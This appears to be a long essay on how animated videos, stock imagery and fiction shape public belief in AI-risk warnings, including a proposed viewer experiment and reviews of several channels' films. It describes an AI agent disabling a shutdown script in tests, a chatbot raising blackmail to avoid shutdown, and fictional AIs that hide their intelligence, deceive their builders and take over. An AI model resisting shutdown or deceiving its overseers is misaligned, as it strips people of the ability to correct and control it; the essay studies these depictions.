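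An animator can't rely on viewers to distinguish an AI's capacity to feel from its autonomy. A robot with large, expressive eyes may look as if it feels, and if the script doesn't say what it can do by itself, viewers may assume that it can also act for itself. People also infer feeling from autonomy. In the first experiment, people who read only about autonomy rated Corion's capacity to feel about 30 points higher.

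Unease followed a different pattern. In Gray and Wegner's experiments, it rose mainly when a computer could feel. A weeping robot might therefore unsettle viewers without making them worry about the future, while a cheerful robot that ignores its instructions might worry them more.

People who thought AI was more harmful also tended to support bans, but describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm without ever raising support for bans. A campaign group that uses a frightening picture to build support for regulation could therefore frighten people without making them more supportive.

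Corion had no body or face. The story of its bad day at work may also have made people sympathise with it, even those who had just read that it felt nothing. Still, the experiments show that a description of one imaginary system can shift opinions about AI as a whole, which is a reason to expect that a single cartoon robot could too.

### Five versions of one video

A studio and a group of researchers could test the effect of the pictures directly. They would need one short script, one recording of the narrator and five versions of the animation, showing the AI system as a blob, a cute robot, a red eye, a tentacled monster or a diagram with no character.

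A good scene to use would be the one in which an AI agent gets a shutdown notice, disables the shutdown script and carries on with its maths problems. The narrator describes this plainly and adds that researchers disagree about the reason. Each event should happen at the same second in every version, with the same music and about the same amount of movement. If the monster lunges at the switch while the blob drifts towards it, the comparison will partly be of how they move.

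Ideally, two artists would draw each version, making ten films in all, so that one unusually charming robot would be less likely to distort the result. Baake and colleagues' study was open to this kind of distortion because it used only one video for each presenter.

Researchers would assign each viewer at random to one film and measure four things separately.

| Measure | What viewers answer |
|---|---|
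| Intent | What was the system trying to do, and why? |
| Danger | How likely is it that AI systems will seriously harm large numbers of people in the next 20 years? |
| Plausibility | Could an AI system that exists today do what the video showed? |
| Understanding | What did the system do when the notice arrived, and what did the narrator say about the reason? |

The question about intent should come first and let viewers answer in their own words, because a list of options would suggest motives. If people who saw the robot write "it was scared of dying" and people who saw the diagram write "it was finishing the list", the picture has supplied a motive that the narrator didn't. Viewers could then rate whether the system planned, wanted or felt anything.

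Reani and colleagues measured risk with a single item, which would be too narrow here. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) measures the perceived threat of different AI functions separately, and people found decision-making more threatening than recognition, prediction or recommendation. They were also less worried about AI in medical treatment than in hiring or lending. Similarly, a viewer might leave the video more worried about agents with access to their own controls but no more worried about a hospital scanner, and a single question about "AI" would not show the difference. Viewers should also rate how creepy they found the video, so that researchers can distinguish unease from a judgement about danger.

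Researchers can check viewers' answers about plausibility and understanding against the facts. Language models have already disabled a shutdown mechanism in tests, so a viewer who thinks no existing system could do this is mistaken. A version of the scene that frightens viewers more but also leads more of them to make this mistake would be a poor choice for a warning.

The study would have to be fairly large, because the effects of words and descriptions in the experiments above were mostly between a tenth and a third of a standard deviation. Researchers would need about 560 viewers for each version, or 2,800 altogether, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between the diagram and each of the four characters. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many. The researchers should also include comprehension questions, and test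 their rule for excluding careless answers on a small group, then finalize it before the main study.

The same people should answer again about four weeks later, without rewatching the film. Bingaman et al. and Silva Luna et al. both measured reactions right after people read or saw the material, so neither study shows whether the effects last. A month later, viewers may remember the tentacles and forget that the researchers disagreed about the reason. If a third of participants didn't return, the study would need to start with about 4,200 people to keep 2,800.

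Repeating the questions might lead people to repeat their earlier answers, but using new ones could recreate the problem with the statements about losing control. Researchers could write two matched sets of questions, give half the viewers the first set straight after the film and the second set later, and reverse the order for the other half. At the end of the second session, they could also ask everyone to complete the phrase "AI is like", as Cheng and colleagues did. If people who saw the monster wrote about monsters more often than the others, the picture would still be affecting how they described AI.

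This design would show which of the five versions affects viewers differently, but not which feature is responsible, since a monster and a cute robot differ in shape, colour, eyes and more. A second round could take the most interesting version and change one feature at a time. It could also add a frightening narration alongside the plain one. The survey with the film villains suggests that the monster might have little effect when the narration calmly describes the shutdown and more when it warns about the end of humanity, but testing that with all five versions would take at least twice as many viewers.

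## Do science-fiction images and stories make a warning less believable?

A viewer who dismisses a warning about AI as science fiction may mean that the event could never happen, that the story doesn't make sense, or that the people telling it can't be trusted. A viewer can make one of these judgements without the others. A heist film can have a hole in its plot even though thieves do rob banks, while a vampire film can make sense without making anyone fear vampires. Someone may also find a story about an AI takeover coherent and possible, but still distrust the video because a campaign group paid for it.

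Almost no experiments have tested this. The American survey that showed people an image of a Terminator measured their support for AI, not whether they believed a warning. The debate therefore rests mostly on arguments and reactions from people who chose to leave a comment.

### A film is not a precedent

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complains that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard was a comparison with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He argues that people treat such films as historical cases. When one person suggests building a very smart AI, another asks whether that didn't lead to nuclear war, as if recalling an event on another planet. He accepts that few people take the films for prophecies, since *Terminator* fans didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997,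 the date of the films' nuclear war.

Yudkowsky had also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, an advanced but not very powerful traveller in a Vernor Vinge novel. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was making excuses for a fictional character.

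Fiction is a poor guide to what is likely because writers choose events for drama. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning wouldn't be much fun to watch, though this may be much more probable than heroes beating back an army of robots. Correcting for that bias isn't enough, because a storyteller also has to settle every detail. Yudkowsky parodies a story that gives probabilities instead, in which the hero has a 30 per cent chance of carrying a titanium sword, a 20 per cent chance of an iron crowbar and a 45 per cent chance of a black discus.

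Each detail a writer adds makes the whole story less likely, though vivid details probably make it feel more real. If a plot needs ten independent things to happen and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all ten happening is about 11 per cent.

Yudkowsky also describes the problem in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds. A scenario as specific as *The Matrix* might need 100 bits to become as likely as not. After 98 bits its odds are 1 to 4, or 20 per cent, and five more bits raise them to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to establish that a scenario deserves attention, a step people skip when they start by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true.

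This argument applies to people who dismiss the warning as much as to people who worry about it. A film can't make a robot uprising more or less likely, so "that's just *The Terminator*" doesn't answer a warning that comes with its own evidence. Yudkowsky also claims that a two-hour film seriously damages people's judgement. That is a prediction about psychology, and the research he cites for it studied the influence of briefly glimpsed words, not films.

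### What a story can do

The strongest argument for stories is that some viewers can't see how a computer program could hurt anybody, and a story can show them a possible way. Every step in the story has to be possible for it to answer the objection that such a thing can't happen. Even then, it doesn't show how likely that sequence of steps is.

People who make videos about AI risk tend to give a simple reason for telling stories. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he was moving from industry news to narratives about how AI might take over because telling stories evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade Research, found that strangers in bars and airports weren't interested in terms like "recursive self-improvement" but were happy to talk once he said he thought everyone might die.

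Spartz also described a video that flopped at first. It covered an Anthropic test in which a chatbot raised the possibility of using blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video then got 10 million views. If nothing else changed, the new title clearly got more people to click. It may also have made some viewers trust the channel less because they felt the title oversold the experiment, and the view count would include them.

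### Robots at the top of the page

Much of the criticism of science-fiction imagery is about news photographs and stock art. Maggie Mustaklem, a design researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Reuters Institute that nobody would illustrate an article about apples with a photo of a pear, yet editors put robots above articles about large language models. She doesn't blame journalists much, because stock libraries offer little besides blue brains, cyborgs, and robots touching screens of code. The pictures have hardly changed in 10 to 25 years, even though the technology has changed completely.

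Mustaklem thinks a robot or a lone brain makes AI look cleverer than it is, and that the futuristic style distracts people from the AI already on their phones. She suggests that the same technology would look very different to the workers in Kenya who label its training data. Her first complaint holds up least well today, because she was speaking in 2024 and described most AI as narrow, which is a poor description of agents that now carry out long tasks with little supervision. A robot is still the wrong picture, because these agents have no bodies.

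Better Images of AI, a London organisation, commissions artists to make alternative images of AI that anyone can use under a Creative Commons licence. One collage uses mirrors reflecting a variety of people to show that AI data comes from humans. Another picture shows a young woman whose braided hair forms a structure of lines and spheres, like the connections and nodes of a neural network. Both bring people back into images of AI, although a viewer might need the caption to see how they relate to AI.

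Mustaklem admires the project but couldn't use any of its pictures for a healthcare client. She advises journalists to work out what kind of AI the article is about, choose an image specific to that use, and ask the writer for keywords, since the writer knows what the system does. An image generator won't necessarily help, because its training data contains the same clichés. When the interviewer asked ChatGPT for a picture of recent developments in AI, it produced a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens.

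Pictures of robots may be less common than critics suppose, at least in some newspapers. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from 589 articles about AI in six German newspapers and magazines. They compared 2019 with the year after ChatGPT's release and recorded the kinds of objects in each image.

| Share of all objects in the images | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
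|---|---|---|
| Humans | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers and their parts | 9% | 13% |

Most of the humans pictured were people in the news story, such as scientists, managers and artists. This is a sensible way to illustrate an article, but an animator has to show the AI itself. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues classified 37 per cent of the objects in 2019 as attempts to do that, and 23 per cent in the later period. Robots were rare in the coverage as a whole, but if they all belong to that group, they made up about four in ten of these attempts in 2019 and three in ten later. Of the 67 robots in the later period, 97 per cent were humanoid.

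Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also found no striking mismatch between pictures and articles. Only 8 per cent of the later articles on generative AI, which produces text or images, came with a picture of a robot. Robots appeared most often with articles on reinforcement learning. The researchers consider this pairing largely suitable because engineers typically use that method in robotics. That judgement is generous, since developers also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots and game-playing programs that have no body.

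The six publications were all serious national titles, so the study's findings may not hold for tabloids, YouTube or other countries. The researchers cite an automated analysis of news articles collected by the website AI Topics, in which robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. None of this work measured whether readers believed an article less when it had a robot picture. Better Images of AI and other critics warn that robot pictures encourage unrealistic expectations and hide the people responsible for AI. These effects are plausible but still need testing.

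### Flatworms, bees and squirrels

*A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024), a 17-minute film by the large German science channel Kurzgesagt, raises the comparison to science fiction before viewers can. According to the subtitles on VoiceTube, a language-learning site, the narrator warns that humanity is about to create something that may end its rule over the Earth, concedes that this sounds like science fiction, and then goes back in time to the first brains.

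The film traces intelligence back to flatworms, which had brains 500 million years ago. Brains use a lot of energy, so most animals evolved only enough intelligence for a few tasks. Human ancestors slowly developed a more general kind, which the narrator compares to replacing a screwdriver with a multi-tool, and people took over the planet. The narrator then compares the AI programs of the 1960s to flatworms and calls the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 "maybe a bee". ChatGPT is described as much broader but still narrow. The next step would be an AI system as general as a human, which its owners could copy a million times and put to work as scientists. If such systems improved themselves, people might become to them what squirrels are to people.

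This method makes a strange future look like the next stage of a familiar history. It helps viewers judge whether the event could happen, because one species did become far more powerful than the rest by being more intelligent. But it also places every mind on a single ladder, and a chess program that no human will ever beat again fits poorly at the level of a bee. Kurzgesagt's own source list for the film includes a paper arguing that there is no "one cognition", since dogs are good at reading people and crows at using tools.

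The squirrel comparison also suggests some human motives. The narrator says nobody knows what a superintelligent system would want, then points out that humans haven't been kind to animals they consider less intelligent. An unkind AI system is easier to imagine than one with no attitude towards people.

The narrator hedges more than the opening suggests, saying "We simply don't know" and "This is all speculative". The source list quotes what appears to be an earlier draft, in which some researchers fear that self-improvement "may be inevitable and worse: incredibly fast". The finished narration omits the word "inevitable" and a line about the scary possibility of a sudden breakthrough.

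The source list also helps viewers judge whether to trust the film. It names three experts who gave feedback, one of whom worked at OpenAI at the time. It discloses that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, sponsors the channel and supports several of the organisations cited, but had no influence on the film. It gives a source for the view that AI with general intelligence is impossible in principle, a view the film doesn't mention.

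Then the film turns into an advertisement. The narrator asks how long people have until they must face their future with AI, then says, "Luckily, you still have plenty of time to prepare for it", if you take the sponsor's online courses. The description under the video offers viewers who are scared of an AI takeover a "Survival Kit for the Future" from the channel's shop. A viewer who had accepted every step of the argument could reasonably wonder how seriously the channel takes it.

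### When humans play the AI

Two Rational Animations films use stories that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. In the first, the animators avoid drawing an AI system by giving its part to humanity. When Writer (2024) posted *That Alien Message* to a forum, commenters ended up arguing about whether the story was a good analogy.

The story takes place in a world where an Einstein is one in a thousand instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one star every 1.005 seconds. People work out that the changes encode an image in binary. The first image contains roughly four million bits and takes about a month and a half to arrive. A slightly different image comes ten years later, and scientists start to infer the physics of a world with five dimensions. After a thousand years they have enough frames to see tentacled beings who are trying to teach them the word "rock".

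The beings are less intelligent than the humans watching them, but they run the humans' universe as a simulation and could switch it off. So humanity pretends to be slow. Most people go into frozen storage while a small crew studies the beings, gets access to their version of the internet and tricks them into making proteins that assemble into tiny machines. This takes a million years for the humans but only about three hours for the beings. A few days later the humans take over, and the beings never quite understand what happened.

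The people in this story stand for an AI system, and the tentacled beings stand for its human builders, the reverse of the shoggoth picture. Viewers can follow what a fast and clever prisoner would do without having to imagine an alien mind, because the story gives the prisoner a human motive. They understand at once why people would hide their intelligence from somebody who could delete them. The story doesn't provide the separate argument needed to show that an AI system would fear deletion, or that a million copies of it would keep a secret together.

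A physicist who writes as titotal called it "a really fun short story, and a really bad analogy for AI risk". He objected that the humans in the story have a whole universe to experiment with, whereas an AI system has only the computers that people give it. Real developers would also have met many weaker AI systems first, some of which would probably have misbehaved and made them more cautious. His sharpest complaint was that the humans work out how the beings evolved and reproduce from a video of them touching a rock, though chemistry in five dimensions might allow countless other explanations.

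titotal had already written a long essay against a stronger claim in Yudkowsky's original. According to that claim, a superintelligence with a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. titotal replied that falling apples don't even show that masses attract each other. Two apples weighing 100 grams each, half a metre apart, pull on each other with a force of about 0.000000000003 newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. (titotal makes the resulting acceleration about ten times too small, which doesn't affect the argument.) On video, both apples simply fall at the same rate and don't move towards each other. A camera on an accelerating spaceship would record the same thing.

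The essay includes a picture of an apple and one of some grass for readers to study. titotal then reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that contains no general relativity. A reader pointed out that a video might also be an animation that follows no physics at all.

The objection is strong against the apple but weaker against the film, whose scientists get millions of bits, several images and decades of work before they claim to understand the physics. Their leap to alien biology is still hard to defend. But a warning about AI doesn't need such feats of inference, because language models learn from a large part of what humans have written, including physics textbooks. A viewer who decides that the film is impossible for titotal's reasons has learned little about whether a real system could deceive its developers.

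Others in the discussion defended the story on narrower grounds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the analogy was poor but found it a fairly reasonable way to get a feel for why a vastly superhuman system with the wrong goals would be a problem. A commenter called mako yass thought no analogy was strong enough to reason from. He wrote that some people carry "a little bag of stories" and act on whichever one looks most like the present. He thought they should build a model of how things work and use stories to test it, which is good advice, but a video can't make its viewers follow it.

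### Correct heaps

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), which Rational Animations turned into a film in January 2023, describes creatures who have strange values but otherwise behave much like people. They all care about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They agree that 23 and 29 are correct, but can't say why. A leader once declared 91 correct, and his followers built heaps of 91 for centuries until educated opinion turned against the number. A nuclear war between two countries over heaps of 1,957 ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

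The narrator never states the rule, which is that a correct heap contains a prime number of pebbles, one that can't be divided into smaller equal groups of more than one pebble. Neither 91 (7 × 13) nor 1,957 (19 × 103) is prime. The pebblesorters are about to build AI. A few worry that it might prefer heaps of 8, but most find this absurd because they are sure that any mind clever enough to be dangerous would immediately see that 8 is wrong.

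Viewers can see the creatures' mistake because they don't care about pebbles themselves. An AI system could quickly discover the rule about primes and, like the viewer, have no interest in following it. Viewers can then ask whether people make the same mistake when they assume that a superintelligent system would naturally be kind. The creatures have wars, regrets and works of art, so the only thing about their minds that is hard to understand is what they want. A monster or a robot with glowing eyes would make this harder to see, because its strange appearance would seem to explain its strange goal.

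Readers disagreed about whether the pebblesorter story had to be believable. One found it odd that a species with computers had never noticed prime numbers, which "messed with my suspension of disbelief for a bit". Others replied that a thought experiment didn't have to be plausible. If the creatures knew the rule, they could program it, and if the rule were too complicated for them, readers wouldn't spot it either. The story therefore depends on this gap in the plot, which probably does little harm to the warning because nobody will mistake pebblesorters for a forecast.

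A more serious risk is that viewers learn the wrong lesson. One reader argued that an AI system would easily work out that its makers meant primes, so anyone who told it to build correct heaps would get what they wanted. But the story includes a counterexample, an imagined AI whose builder told it to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, and understanding primes would give that system no reason to stop. Another reader was unsure of the story's point, and a third hadn't noticed the primes until someone else mentioned them.

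### Cutouts, clay and anxiety

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 2026 feature documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, puts animation between interviews with experts. Roher, who is about to become a father, wants to know what sort of world his child will grow up in. Next Best Picture (2026) reports that he draws and paints throughout and that the film animates his pictures in watercolour, pencil, stop-motion and clay. Big Picture Big Sound describes short, witty sequences that outline history, define jargon or illustrate abstract ideas literally.

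These sequences seem to show the debate about AI more than the inside of any machine. FilmSpeak's review mentions computer-made images of "the AI overlords at the top of a 'mountain of anxiety'". "Overlords" could mean superintelligent machines or the executives who build them, and a viewer would fear very different things depending on which was meant.

Critics disagreed about the film's tone. Next Best Picture thought the pictures made abstract ideas tangible, while Book and Film Globe found the "cutesy animations" too sugary, a way to make an unpleasant message easier to accept. TheWrap's review (2026) called the film an unproductive "both-sides documentary" that couldn't keep up with the technology. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* liked it for trying to start a conversation more than to reach conclusions.

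Handmade drawings could have an advantage that none of these critics tested. A photorealistic robot army looks like real footage, so viewers may mistake fiction for history, while a wobbly clay figure is obviously somebody's idea of the future. Researchers could easily test whether viewers judge the two differently by setting the same narration to both styles of animation.

### A presenter and some props

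The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours took a different approach with its YouTube channel AI in Context, where Aric Floyd, a former actor, tells the story on camera with professional lighting, studio sets and props from Amazon and a prop house. The first video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, retold AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario of how AI development could go. The second covered a real event, in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started calling itself MechaHitler.

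*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (ChanaMessinger, 2025) reports that the team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views.

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Approximate cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
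| Reported cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

Viewers watched each video for a little over nine minutes on average, so most people who clicked didn't hear the whole argument. A newsletter sent to half a million people also helped the first video. ChanaMessinger credits that video's success partly to its story, which makes people want to know what happens next, and partly to its topic, since other channels had also done well with AI 2027.

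Commenters who disliked the first video called it too speculative and alarmist, or said it put too much faith in language models that only predict text. The second video also drew complaints of alarmism, but ChanaMessinger doesn't list speculation among the main complaints, which makes sense because the Grok episode really happened. Viewers argued about whether the video was too hard on Musk or too soft. Using a real event instead of a scenario may therefore shift the dispute from whether the story could happen to whether the storyteller is fair. This is only a suggestion, since it rests on two videos and no count of the comments.

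A human presenter doesn't settle the matter of trust either. Some viewers guessed that Floyd himself was AI-generated because he seemed too perfect.

The team admits it has no good data on who watches or whether the videos change what anybody does. ChanaMessinger guesses that an hour of viewing could be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website. On those guesses, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33 for the first video. When a reader who works on animal welfare asked what the videos were supposed to achieve, ChanaMessinger replied that the team hadn't yet settled on a final measure and didn't know how much impact it was having. Likes made up 97 per cent of ratings, but they don't show whether the videos persuaded anyone, since people can like a video as entertainment without believing it.

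### Why did Sable do that?

In its third long film, released in March 2026, the channel tried to present a whole argument for worrying about losing control of AI. The film adapts *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares with a fictional AI system called Sable at its centre. ChanaMessinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*, explain that the film combines Sable's story with current research and interviews, including some with people who hold other views of the book, and that the team tells viewers where it disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares.

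One viewer, Simon Newstead, praised the production but couldn't follow Sable's actions. He didn't understand how Sable had stopped its competitors. He also asked about the virus it released, "why did it stop at 10%", and guessed that Sable might have wanted to gain power by helping with the response. He found the extinction at the end just as puzzling, and said that if the point was that people wouldn't know the reason, the film should have made that clear. Another viewer thought the film might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on one.

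Newstead complains that the story doesn't make sense. He doesn't say that an AI system couldn't release a virus, or that he distrusts the channel. But a less patient viewer who can't see why the system would release one might easily conclude that it wouldn't.

Scriptwriters face a difficulty because the warning depends partly on the claim that people may not understand an advanced system's goals. If the narrator explains all of Sable's goals, Sable seems like a human villain with a plan. If the narrator explains none of them, Sable's actions look arbitrary, like the ball's jump in the infant experiments after the researchers removed the obstacle. Viewers who can't find a purpose behind those actions may blame the writer.

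One solution is to keep the final goal hidden but make the reason for each step clear. A person who doesn't know where a driver is going can still understand why she stops for petrol. Similarly, a narrator could say that nobody knows what Sable ultimately wants, then show what each action gets it: more computers, fewer rivals, or fewer people able to switch it off. If the virus stops spreading, viewers need to see what Sable would have lost by letting it continue, such as the workers who keep its power stations running.
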